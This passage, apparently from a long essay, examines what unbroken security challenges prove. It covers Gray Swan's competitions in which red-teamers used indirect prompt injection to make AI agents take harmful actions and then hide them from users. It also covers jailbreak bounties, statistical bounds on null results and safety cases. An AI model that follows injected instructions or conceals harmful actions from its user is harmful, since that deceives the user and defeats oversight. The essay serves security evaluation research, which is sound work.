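In most scenarios, participants also had to hide the attack: the agent had to take the harmful action and then give the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. This is a realistic goal, since many users read only the final answer, but it makes the win condition stricter. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the concealment condition, compared with about a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5. Counting every harmful action would have made Gemini's reported rate roughly twice as high and Opus's roughly four times as high. For some harms that is the better measure, because a user whose private files have been stolen gains little from finding out afterwards.

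Participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted 67,634 of their attempts. Overall, 12.8% of submissions succeeded, but Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2%. Because of that choice alone, the difference between the 27.1% for indirect attacks in 2025 and the 3.2% here doesn't show that agents became more secure. The models, scenarios and win conditions also differed.

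### Results by model

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's smaller models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 models were also among the hardest to attack. All three companies have since released newer models.

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models (slightly fewer on those that can't process images). For three models, the paper's text gives both rates, which allows a direct comparison between fresh attempts and attacks selected because they had worked:

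| Model | All attempts in the competition | Selected successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 4.8% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |

Selection raised the rates five- or sixfold. The rates also depended on which model an attack had already beaten. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A strong model will therefore look safer on a benchmark made up mainly of attacks on weak models than on a benchmark made up of attacks on its closest rivals.

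The results for Opus 4.5 also show the limits of the formula for repeated attempts. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it and broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. If the attempts had been spread evenly, each with an independent 0.5% chance of success, participants would have broken it in about 30. The successes were evidently concentrated in a few scenarios, either because those were easier or because participants kept reusing what worked there. Raising an attempt limit may therefore produce many more successes but few new kinds of failure.

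One participant submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Gray Swan had removed exact duplicates, but an attack counted again if its wording changed slightly. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger collection of attacks may hide this kind of repetition. Schneier's ten analysts who all try the obvious attacks have the same problem, but here the repetition inflates the number of successes.

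The ranking has several other weaknesses:

- GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main waves, so its result covers fewer scenarios.
- Kimi K2 and two other models could not process images and skipped the computer-screen scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in these, with a success rate of 16.2%, so its overall rate is not directly comparable with theirs.
- The organisers turned off step-by-step reasoning for most models, but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kimi K2 was somewhat easier to attack without it in the later reruns.

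Still, the large differences are probably real. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and the success rate was not clearly related to the number of attackers. Successes also rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, which suggests joining late would have distorted a model's rate less than in the invented example above. Successes against some models did increase suddenly, possibly when someone discovered a reusable attack.

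Dziemian and colleagues go too far in describing their rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability in a single turn. They reason that participants knew more about the target than real attackers usually do. Generous access makes attacks easier, but a more skilled group with the same access might have succeeded more often. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off any separate filters that would normally screen for attacks, so the results apply to the models themselves and can't show how secure the finished products were.

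### The later rounds and the $300,000 bounty

Gray Swan now holds these competitions regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds on indirect attacks in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 19 public competitions on all subjects.

The largest competition, a bounty called Indirect Prompt Injection Black, opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November. Participants attacked agents running in the software that companies use in production. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that all models on the public platform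 have their guardrails on. The bounty's results should therefore be better evidence about finished products than those of the earlier competition, which left filters out.

Reflection entered its new model, Beam. In the company's own tests with one fixed attack, Beam carried out the attacker's goal in 3.1% of episodes on one benchmark and 3.6% on another. Adding a short instruction to ignore commands in retrieved material cut these rates to 0.3% and zero. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that such a test doesn't measure robustness to attackers who adapt, which is one reason a company might want outsiders to attack its model.

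Reflection also commissioned Gray Swan to attack Beam with an automated system that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts at indirect injection, and at getting help with cyberattacks and several other harms, rarely succeeded, but the system still found a working attack in most scenarios. A low success rate per attempt can therefore coexist with a high chance that a persistent attacker will eventually succeed. These results don't show that the added instruction failed, because the agents in the injection tests ran in different software from those in Reflection's own tests.

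Comparisons between rounds will also depend on who takes part. In Gray Swan's first competition, in September 2024, skilled participants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. Fredrikson told Kahn that models have become much more robust since then, but that attacking agents takes more technical expertise, so fewer people are both able and willing to do it. About 15,000 people belong to the platform's online community, and he said the number would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked to keep members engaged. If success rates fall in future rounds, better models may be only part of the reason. The organisers could check by giving the same experienced attackers an older model alongside the new ones.

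## How challenge rules differ and which way each one biases the result

A rule biases a challenge if it makes an unbroken result more or less likely than it would be against a real attacker of the same skill. Most of the rules in the seven cases make it more likely, because they take away something a real attacker would have. A few make it less likely, because they give contestants more than a real attacker could expect.

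| Case | Excluded targets and methods | Attacker access | Win condition | Time | Participants | Reward and disclosure terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram's contests | 2013: a dishonest server. 2014: careless users, old apps | 2013: traffic log, app code. 2014: control of the server | Find a secret email address | 2½ to 3 months | Anyone; number unknown | $200,000, then $300,000; winner explains the attack |
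| Swiss Post's 2019 test | Cantons, printers, flooding, social engineering, most attacks on voters' devices | Source code, test voting cards | Any useful finding from attacking the system | 4 weeks | Anyone; 80 people filed reports | 100 to 50,000 francs; publication after a wait |
| RSA and SIKE prize problems | Flaws in software and in everyday use | Complete public design | Find the factors (RSA) or the secret (SIKE) | RSA: 16 years. SIKE: 13 months | Anyone | RSA: up to $200,000. SIKE: $5,000 and $50,000; winner explains the method |
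| Pwn2Own and SDMI | Anything not on the list | Pwn2Own: own copy of the product. SDMI: sample songs, no documentation | Pwn2Own: take control live. SDMI: defeat the protection | Pwn2Own: months to prepare, 30 minutes on stage. SDMI: 3 weeks | Pwn2Own: limited places. SDMI: anyone | Pwn2Own: up to $1 million; vendor gets the details. SDMI: $10,000 in return for secrecy |
| GitHub's and AMD's bounties | GitHub: flooding, other people's software, accepted risks. AMD: interception | GitHub: live service. AMD: own copy of the product | Any new flaw in scope | No closing date | Anyone; GitHub also has an invitation-only tier | GitHub: $250 to $30,000 or more; publication after a fix. AMD: up to $10,000; publication only with consent |
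| Anthropic's and OpenAI's jailbreak challenges | Harms outside the set questions | Chat; Anthropic's demo added instant grading | Answers to every question; top prize for a single method or prompt | 1 week to 3 months | Anthropic's demo: anyone. Most others: selected people | Anthropic: up to $35,000; publishes most figures. OpenAI: up to $50,000; confidential |
| Gray Swan's agent competitions | 2026: direct attacks, vendors' separate filters | Chat, or one item that the agent reads | A harmful outcome, in 2026 usually hidden from the user | 3 to 4 weeks | Anyone; nearly 2,000 people, then 464 | Prize pools of $171,800 and $40,000; most attacks stay private |

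### Rules that favour the defender

Excluding even one target or method rules out every attack that depends on it. Telegram's second contest supported only plain text messages, so nobody could attack the way secret chats handle photos or files. Telegram's standing bounty is broader and covers the official apps, but it generally rejects attacks that require the user to perform "an unlikely sequence of actions", and Telegram decides what counts as unlikely. The bounty also excludes mistakes by outside developers whose apps don't follow Telegram's security guidelines, which the contest's virtual users followed perfectly.

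Strict win conditions, such as OpenAI's single-prompt rule, have the same effect, because they turn partial successes into failures.

Deadlines also favour the defender, since real attackers can usually keep going. A short time limit is realistic only if the attack has to happen during a brief event, such as a vote, and even then an attacker can prepare for years beforehand.

A small reward makes an unbroken result more likely unless people want to solve the problem anyway. RSA Laboratories offered as much as $200,000, according to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*, but researchers went on factoring its numbers after the prizes ended. Few companies can count on such interest. A cap on total payments can also discourage people. In 2019, Swiss Post set its cap at 150,000 francs, enough for only three maximum rewards.

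The timing of a challenge affects whether people report what they find. *Re* (1998), a reply to Schneier's essay, warned that successful attackers may wait until the product ships. Swiss Post held its 2019 test before the new system's first real vote, so a dishonest finder had a reason to wait. The Swiss Federal Chancellery argued that telling a criminal about a weakness would not matter as long as the organisers also learned of it and fixed it. That is true, but if only one person finds the flaw, the organisers depend on that person's honesty.

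Confidentiality terms can make a system look unbroken to outsiders even after an attack has succeeded. Swiss Post now avoids this problem by publishing every finding it accepts. Other rules, such as those for selecting participants, have no clear direction of bias.

### Rules that favour the attacker

Giving contestants extra access makes a break more likely, so surviving the challenge is better evidence of security. Telegram called its second contest "an easier task" than the first because contestants could act as the server. Swiss Post's selected testers had a similar advantage in 2026, and Dauner acknowledges in *Ensuring greater security* (2026) that real votes take place under different conditions. A successful attack under such rules can overstate the danger, because a real attacker would have to get through the outer defences first.

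Publishing the source code gives contestants an advantage over real attackers only if those attackers can't read it. Swiss law requires publication, so contestants in the 2019 test had the same access to the code that real attackers would have. However, critics quoted by the Swiss Federal Chancellery complained that the code was hard to read and its documentation inadequate.

Anthropic's 2025 demo favoured attackers by making it easier to try again. It graded answers instantly, left the filter unchanged all week and did not ban accounts that kept triggering the filter.

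A sponsor can also make the target weaker than the real system. Costello (2021), in *The Case for SIKE*, introduced the two SIKE challenges and put their security at well under 64 bits, meaning an attack should take far fewer than 2^64 steps. Microsoft's *SIKE Cryptographic Challenge* (2021) records that Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto claimed the $5,000 prize for the smaller one within 12 weeks. Their success showed that at least one capable team had worked on the challenge, which made it more informative that the $50,000 prize for the larger one went unclaimed for almost 11 more months.

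### Why generous rules may not offset strict ones

A generous rule can make up for a strict one only if both affect the same attack. Anthropic's one-week limit reduced the time for finding a jailbreak, while instant grading let people do more with that time. The two could roughly balance, although nobody has measured how much instant grading speeds up the search.

Telegram's second contest gave contestants control of the server, which helped them attack the protocol. But the contest could not measure how often real users skip the fingerprint check, because its virtual users always performed it.

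A challenge that bans one kind of attack can make a system look much safer than it is, even if the rules make another kind easier. Suppose a real attacker has a 2% chance of breaking a system's encryption and, independently, a 30% chance of tricking an employee into giving access. The chance that both attacks fail is 0.98 × 0.70, or about 69%. If a challenge bans tricking employees but gives contestants enough extra access to triple their chance of breaking the encryption, to 6%, the system has a 94% chance of surviving the challenge.

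### Narrow tests, broad claims and missing properties

Critics often conflate three faults that each need a different remedy: a narrow test, a narrow test described broadly, and a test that leaves out the property its sponsor wants to claim.

All seven tests were narrow, which is a limitation but misleads nobody if the sponsor is open about it. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Public Intrusion Test* (2019) stated on the first day of the test that it "does not guarantee the security of the system". Microsoft described its SIKE challenges as using "toy parameters". To support a broader claim, a sponsor has to widen the test or find other evidence.

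Several sponsors have described narrow tests too broadly. In its 2019 announcement, Swiss Post did not mention the exclusions and reported that attempts to overload the system "were unsuccessful" even though the rules banned such attempts. Only people willing to break the rules would have tried, so their failure is poor evidence about a determined attack. In July 2026, Dauner wrote that "no one has found a critical security gap" in Swiss Post's e-voting system so far. This can be true only of the revised system, because Swiss Post had rated three errors in the earlier one as critical.

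When Telegram announced that its second contest had no winner, it said its contests encouraged outside scrutiny and gave that scrutiny as a reason to trust secret chats more than many alternatives. This claim was too broad because the contest had not tested any alternatives. Dziemian and colleagues also claimed too much when they called Gray Swan's success rates an upper bound, as would a company with a bounty like AMD's if it treated "no valid reports" as "no serious flaws". Correcting the description would fix each of these claims without a new test.

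When the rules leave out a security property, the gap is harder to fix, because neither better wording nor more contestants will supply evidence about that property. Swiss Post's new system was supposed to be completely verifiable, but the 2019 test covered only part of this. Contestants could try to deceive a voter about a vote, but they could not start as a dishonest insider. A system could survive this test and still be unlawful to use. Swissinfo reported that the flaw in the shuffle did not help anyone break in, but the Chancellery said the flaw meant that the system did not meet the legal requirements.

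Telegram's first contest would have the same fault if anyone cited it as evidence that secret chats keep messages from the server, but Telegram later described it only as a contest "to decipher intercepted Telegram messages". SDMI's three-week challenge also did not test lasting protection, the property that mattered.

The SIKE challenge shows that an unbroken result can mislead even when the rules don't bias it, because the attack that broke SIKE was within the rules and won the $50,000 prize.

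### When an exclusion is defensible

An exclusion is defensible if the sponsor publishes it beforehand, points to other evidence that covers the risk, and repeats the exclusion when announcing the result. The second condition is the hardest to meet, because a sponsor can have a good reason to exclude an attack without having evidence that the attack would fail.

The Swiss Federal Chancellery's ban on flooding in the 2019 test was defensible as the Chancellery reported it. Its fact sheet, *Test public d'intrusion* (2019), explained that voters who could not reach the website could still vote by post or in person. Federal rules also close the electronic ballot box at noon on Saturday, which leaves time to use a polling station. Anyone can check these facts, though they are less reassuring for voters abroad. The Chancellery repeated the exclusion in its final report, but Swiss Post left it out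 of its own announcement, so the ban was not defensible in Swiss Post's account of the test.

Gray Swan's exclusion of direct attacks from its 2026 competition also passes. Participants knew they could attack only through material the agent would read, and the title of the resulting paper specifies indirect prompt injections. Gray Swan had already measured direct attacks in 2025, but on an earlier set of models, so that evidence covers the general risk better than it covers any particular newer model.

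The Swiss exclusion of social engineering is inadequate because the fact sheet cited no other evidence about how staff or voters respond to fake messages. The Swiss Federal Chancellery published the exclusion and repeated it afterwards, and had a good reason for it, because people who know about a public test will be on their guard and won't react realistically. Unannounced exercises with staff could provide some of the missing evidence.

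The gap also weakens the case for excluding voters' devices. The fact sheet's argument was that voters' codes would expose a tampered device. But an attacker could tamper with a device and also persuade the voter not to check the codes, which was the fact sheet's own example of social engineering.

Telegram's exclusion of a dishonest server from its first contest also fails. The rules listed only what contestants could use, so readers had to infer that nobody could attack from the server. Telegram's only safeguard against that risk was its own assurance that it had always controlled the server.

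The evidence used to justify an exclusion can also turn out to be wrong. When the Swiss test opened, the codes were a reasonable answer to the risk from voters' devices, since breaking the code system was in scope. Then Haines and colleagues showed that a dishonest device could submit a nonsense vote and still get the right codes. After that, the exclusion was not defensible until Swiss Post fixed the flaw.

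## What can be inferred when nobody reports a break

Even a defensible exclusion limits how much an unbroken result can show. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the size of that limit. Write A for "a practical attack on this system exists" and N for "nobody reported a break". The rule is

P(A | N) = P(N | A) × P(A) / P(N),

where the bar means "given". In words, take the probability of an attack before the challenge, multiply it by the chance of a null result if an attack exists, and divide by the overall chance of a null result.

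Suppose an observer starts out 80% sure that a practical attack exists. If there is one, the observer gives it a 60% chance of lying in scope. If it lies in scope, the observer gives participants a 50% chance of finding and reporting it. The chance of a null result despite an attack is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. If no attack exists, a null result is certain. So

P(A | N) = (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) = 0.56 / 0.76 ≈ 0.74.

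The null result lowers 80% only to about 74%. The arithmetic is easier to follow with 100 systems that all fit the description:

| | This search | A perfect search |
|---|---|---|
| No practical attack exists | 20 | 20 |
| An attack exists, but only outside the scope | 32 | 32 |
| An attack exists in scope, and nobody reports it | 24 | 0 |
| *Systems that end up "unbroken"* | *76* | *52* |
| Share of the unbroken systems that have an attack | 74% | 62% |

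A larger prize or a bigger crowd can bring the observer's figure closer to 62% but not below it, because 32 of the systems have a weakness that the exclusions barred anyone from using.

A sponsor can use the same formula to compare improvements. Repeating the contest with new participants, who again have a 50% chance of success, lowers the probability from 74% to 69%. Widening the original contest's scope from 60% to 90% lowers it by the same amount, if participants search the wider scope equally well. A second contest under the wider rules then lowers the probability to 57%, a level that repeated contests under the narrow rules could never reach.

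After a null result, the observer should also think an attack is more likely to exist only outside the scope than within it. The probability of an attack in scope falls from 48% to 32%, while the probability of one only outside the scope rises from 32% to 42%.

All three inputs are judgements, and people will disagree about them. For some systems, the starting probability can be based on past results. Cryptanalysts later broke a quarter of the post-quantum designs that were unbroken after the first round of NIST's competition, so an observer might start with a 25% probability that a similar design can be broken. If nobody reports a break, that probability falls to 19%, with the other two figures unchanged.

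### Counting hours

The 50% in the example stands for the quality of the search. Sponsors rarely know this, but some know roughly how many hours participants worked. If attackers break a system at a constant average rate of r breaks per hour of work, the chance of no break in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. So if T hours of work produce no break, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/T.

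If none of n patients has a complication, the risk could still be as high as 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and doctors use it too. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact bound for small trials, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 30 patients, the exact bound is 9.5%, and the rule gives 10%.

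The 3,000 hours that Anthropic usually cites for its first jailbreak bounty give a bound of one break per 1,000 hours. At that rate, fifty people attacking a system full time for a year, or about 100,000 hours in total, would break it about 100 times. To lower the bound to one break in 100,000 hours, a sponsor would need 300,000 hours of attacks with no break reported, which would cost $37.5 million at Schneier's rate for a cryptanalyst.

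The 100 breaks are an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who choose a 95% bound out of caution can go wrong by using it as an estimate in later calculations. In drug safety, for example, regulatory guidance applies the rule of three to side effects that appear only after a drug is on the market, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make those effects look more common than they are.

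The more serious problem for a challenge is that the rule assumes the hours are independent, worked by equally skilled people, and representative of a real attack. Duplication, which Schneier complained about, means the hours are not independent. If the 3,000 hours came from ten teams that each spent 300 hours on the same ideas, they count as only 300 hours of searching. The bound is then one break per 100 hours, so the 100,000 hours of real attack could produce up to 1,000 breaks.

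Unequal skill has a similar effect. If only a third of the hours came from people with any chance of success, the bound for people with that level of skill is three breaks per 1,000 hours. Contestants also spend all their time on attacks that the rules allow, whereas a criminal would attack wherever the system looks weakest.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions about any report of zero events. The first is how thoroughly the investigators looked, and the second is how many patients they followed and for how long. A count of hours helps answer the second question but does little to answer the first.

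### Counting people

The same bounty had 183 active participants. Suppose that 1% of the world's capable attackers could break a given system. If the participants had been drawn at random from all capable attackers, the chance that none of them could break it would be 0.99^183, or about 16%. If only 0.1% of capable attackers could break it, the chance would be 83%.

The exact bound from the medical trials also applies here. If 183 random draws include nobody who can break the system, the 95% upper bound on the share who can is 1.6%. For a population of 10,000 capable attackers, that bound allows for 160 who would succeed. If only 0.1% could break the system, a sponsor would need about 3,000 random draws for a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

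Participants are not a random sample of attackers. They hear about the challenge, decide that the prize is worth their time, and often have to pass a selection panel. This can help the sponsor. If 0.1% of all attackers could break the system, and they are ten times as likely as others to take part, they make up about 1% of participants, and the chance that none of them takes part drops from 83% to 16%.

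It can also weaken the inference, because people who can sell an attack for more elsewhere, as VUPEN could, may stay away. If they are one-tenth as likely to take part, a 1% share becomes 0.1%, and the chance that none of them takes part rises from 16% to 83%. Nobody has measured this factor for any of the seven cases. Outside experts broke Anthropic's two-stage filter and bounty participants did not, which is a discouraging sign.

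### What failure-free testing can establish

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear reactors have a closely related problem. When a program has run for a long time without failing, they need to know how much longer it will do so. Some aircraft systems must have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what testing alone can establish. They began with an observer who has no opinion about the failure rate and treats every rate as equally plausible. If the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

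t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After any period without failure, the program thus has an even chance of lasting as long again. For an even chance of a billion more hours, the engineers would first have to test it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula, a system that has gone unbroken for 3,000 hours in a challenge has a 3% chance of surviving another 100,000.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that such an observer is unrealistic, since most people have some reason to think very high failure rates are unlikely. So they asked what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a program had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer would already have to put that chance at 46%. The test adds only four percentage points, and the rest of the confidence has to come from other evidence, such as a simple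 design or a long record with similar products.

Some readers took this as a fixed limit on what anyone can show about software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini replied that they had never set a fixed limit, and that the limit depends on the system and the evidence. By then, faster computers had made much longer tests feasible. The remaining doubts were increasingly about the tests themselves, such as whether the program that checks the results catches every failure. The same doubt applies to an AI challenge with an automated grader.

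### From failures to attacks

Reliability testing works only if the test inputs resemble the ones the system will receive in use. Engineers call those inputs and their frequencies the operational profile, and for a reactor's shutdown system they can estimate it from the plant's design and history. But an attacker looks for an input that makes the system fail, however rare that input is in normal use. A ballot file whose name contains a command would almost never turn up by chance in an election, but the Michigan team needed only one such file to break into the Washington, D.C. system.

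In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues tried to apply reliability methods to security. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead of time, since a system that nobody attacks can run forever without a breach. Effort would include money and skill as well as hours, so it could cover a bribe, which takes no time but is more likely to work if it is larger. An owner could then describe a system's security by the average effort to the next breach, much as an engineer describes reliability by the average time to the next failure.

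Littlewood and colleagues' own analysis shows how difficult this would be. Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, which should lower their success rate over time, but they also learn about the system, which should raise it. These effects might cancel out and leave the constant rate that the rule of three assumes, but Littlewood and colleagues had no data to show that they do. They concluded that security will never have a fixed operational profile, because attackers abandon approaches that fail and invent ones that nobody had imagined.

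They also questioned whether effort can simply be added up, so that many small attacks are equivalent to a few large ones with the same total. The 3,000 hours in Anthropic's bounty average about 16 hours per active participant. Suppose it takes 40 hours to learn enough about a system to have any chance of breaking it. If everyone stopped after 16, the 3,000 hours would be no evidence that the system could withstand a single attacker who worked for three months.

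Experiments give some support to this worry. Researchers invited students to attack a real computer network and recorded what they did. From these records, *Security intrusion process* (1997) proposes that attackers first learn about the system, then try standard attacks, and finally devise new ones. It expects few successes while attackers are still learning, and those mostly by luck. *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014) tested the common assumption that intrusions happen at a constant average rate. Other statistical models fitted its data better, and a system's later intrusions tended to take less time than its earlier ones.

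### Conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood and Strigini's method needs a full prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify one. With conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only a few beliefs, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the least favourable answer any of those priors gives.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give an example. An assessor is 75% sure that a program fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. In the worst case that fits this belief, there is a 75% chance that the program fails exactly once in 100,000 uses. There is a 25% chance that it is just worse than the target, where a bad program is most likely to pass the tests. After n tests without failure, the assessor's confidence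 is

0.75 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / [0.75 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.25 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ].

This comes to 88% after 10,000 tests and 98% after 30,000.

Such caution requires many more tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare it with an ordinary prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely. With that prior, 4,602 tests without failure justify 99% confidence that the next 46 uses will also be free of failure. If the assessor commits only to the probabilities of three broad ranges and assumes the worst within them, the same confidence requires between 39,000 and 47,000 tests without failure, depending on where the ranges begin and end.

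Salako and Zhao's most useful result for public challenges is that when an assessor suspects the tests are not independent, tests without failure raise the assessor's confidence at first but eventually lower it. A program that fails once in 100,000 uses should fail about ten times in a million tests. If it never does, the assessor has to consider that the tests may be too easy or that failures are going unnoticed.

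If the program might be perfect, confidence levels off instead, because perfection would also explain an endless clean record. An assessor who starts with a 70% belief in perfection and a 10% belief that successes come in runs can never become more than about 88% confident, however long the testing goes on.

When a challenge stays unbroken for many years, the system may be very strong, or serious attackers may have lost interest long ago, as Matsui suspected of the old FEAL problem. To tell which is true, a sponsor needs evidence that capable people are still trying, and more years without a winner don't provide that evidence.

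Conservative Bayesian inference would suit security better than the rule of three because the assessor can state doubts about the participants explicitly. It still requires a starting belief that evidence can justify and test conditions that resemble real use. Engineers can base the starting belief on similar products and the test conditions on operating records, but a sponsor has no comparable record of the people who will attack the system next year.

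### The cost to break a system

Economists have suggested measuring security in money. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter 2002) defines a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a vulnerability in it. Owners can compare this cost with the value of what they are protecting. A system that costs $1,000 to break may be secure enough to protect $100, as long as a thief can't use the same attack ten times.

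Schechter proposes using rewards to measure the cost to break a product. If a company pays for every new flaw, fixes it, and keeps going until the reports stop, the unclaimed reward is a lower bound on that cost. A claimed reward gives an upper bound, since a criminal could have bought the same attack at that price. A company could then prove that its product is more secure than a rival's by buying an attack on the rival's product for less than its own unclaimed reward. A trusted third party would confirm the purchase and keep the flaw from the rival. One drawback is that the rival's customers would go on using a product with a known flaw.

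He also suggests starting with a low reward and raising it. Suppose one tester can find a flaw for $4,000 and the next best needs $9,000. The first tester would like to wait for a higher reward, but risks losing it to the second once it reaches $9,000. The company learns roughly what the flaw costs to find and does not overpay.

An unclaimed reward implies that a break costs more than the reward if testers can estimate their costs in advance and will sell a break to the company whenever it offers the best price. In bug bounties, rewards often go unclaimed for other reasons. Even under ideal conditions, the cost to break is the lowest cost for anyone in the world, so a single newcomer can suddenly lower it, as Claude did with the NIST seeds.

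Knowing the cost accurately would not give us the risk of an attack either. *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes the strength of software, which rewards might measure, from the risk of using it. The risk also depends on how many adversaries there are and what they stand to gain.

### The 2007 proposal for certified challenges

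The most direct attempt to turn survived challenges into a measure of security came from Lie and Satyanarayanan. Satyanarayanan had sketched the idea in an earlier column, which a colleague quoted in the blog post *Quantifying Security* (2006). The computer scientist Donald Knuth used to send small cheques to readers who found errors in his books, and once he was famous, many kept the cheque as a souvenir instead of cashing it for $2. Satyanarayanan suggested measuring Knuth's fame by the largest cheque that half the recipients would still keep. He proposed measuring security in a similar way, by guarding a secret with a piece of software and inviting the public to attack it. Knuth's cheques were easy to cash, however, so the story also shows that money can go unclaimed even when claiming it isn't hard.

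In the full proposal, a vendor submits its product to an independent certifier and chooses a reward, a time period and a scenario, which states the attacker's goal and limits. The certifier first audits the product and stops if it finds a flaw. Otherwise it opens the challenge to the public. If nobody wins, it issues a certificate that lists the vendor's three choices and has an expiry date.

The vendor pays a fee smaller than the reward, and the certifier pools the fees as an insurer pools premiums. Lie and Satyanarayanan hoped this could fund rewards of several times a yearly salary. They also foresaw that a vendor could commit fraud by hiding a back door in its product and splitting the reward with an accomplice, so the certifier would allow large rewards only for vendors with a good record.

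They reply that Schneier and Spafford were describing badly run contests, in which vendors set their own inconsistent rules and offered too little money. An independent certifier would give competing products similar scenarios so that customers could compare the certificates, and larger rewards would attract skilled people. Anyone who found a break would report it quickly for fear that someone else would report it first.

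This is a good answer on rules and money, but it is less convincing on Schneier's complaint that nobody controls the analysis. Even when a certificate has a large reward and a long period, a customer still can't tell from it how many people tried, or whether they all tried the same thing. The fear of being overtaken also has little effect on someone who can sell the attack elsewhere.

Lie and Satyanarayanan acknowledged not knowing how the reward and the period relate to a product's strength. They doubted that surviving for ten months makes a product ten times as secure as surviving for one, or that $1 million attracts only ten times as many attackers as $100,000. In a discussion reported by USENIX, the security researcher Steven Bellovin objected more fundamentally that software is too brittle for anyone to rate its strength as a building code rates a structure, because a defence has to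 be perfect. Another attendee asked how people were supposed to make decisions in that case.

The certificates would also need a stable population of attackers, because two products that each survived a $100,000 challenge are comparable only if similar people attacked them with similar tools. The tools have changed greatly since 2007, and in 2026 they changed within months, as the rush of AI-assisted entries for Pwn2Own Berlin showed. The expiry date was meant to deal with such changes, but Lie and Satyanarayanan expected it to be a few years away, which looks too long after Claude's attack on HAWK.

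Comparing two products is easier if the same people attack both in the same weeks and under the same rules. The attackers' skill is still unknown, but it affects both results. One attendee at the USENIX discussion recommended such relative measurements. These help when at least one product breaks, or when participants report how far they got. If both prizes go unclaimed and nobody describes the failed attempts, the customer can't tell which product is stronger.

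## What a safety case can claim from a survived challenge

Lie and Satyanarayanan wanted products that survived a challenge to receive a certificate. In a safety case, surviving a challenge is one piece of evidence in a larger argument. The developer starts with a broad claim, such as "this assistant adds little to the risk of a biological attack", and divides it into claims narrow enough to test or ask an expert about. A survived challenge can support one of the narrowest claims, such as "getting past the filter takes a novice a long time". It can seldom support the broad claim directly, because the risk also depends on things that contestants don't test, such as how many people want to carry out an attack and how much the assistant would help them.

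*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) finds that red-teaming exercises end as soon as a model produces harmful content, and that reports on them rarely compare the model's help with what a motivated person could do using ordinary web search. The results therefore don't show how much a successful jailbreak raises the risk, or how much risk the safeguards have removed when testers fail to find one.

### An example safety case

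Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out a full argument for a hypothetical developer. Its assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. A novice here has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The top claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk above a set threshold, which the developer might express in expected deaths a year. Three claims support it:

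- The assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk from that route stays below the threshold.
- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is in use.

A challenge provides evidence only for part of the second claim. The first claim depends on how experts interpret tests of the model's abilities, and the third depends on the developer's commitments. Anthropic's contractor chats, which ran for 11 months without its biological filters, show how the third can fail. Roughly 50,000 people had this access, according to Constantin. Attacking the filters could not have revealed that they were off in these chats.

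### From hours of attack to risk

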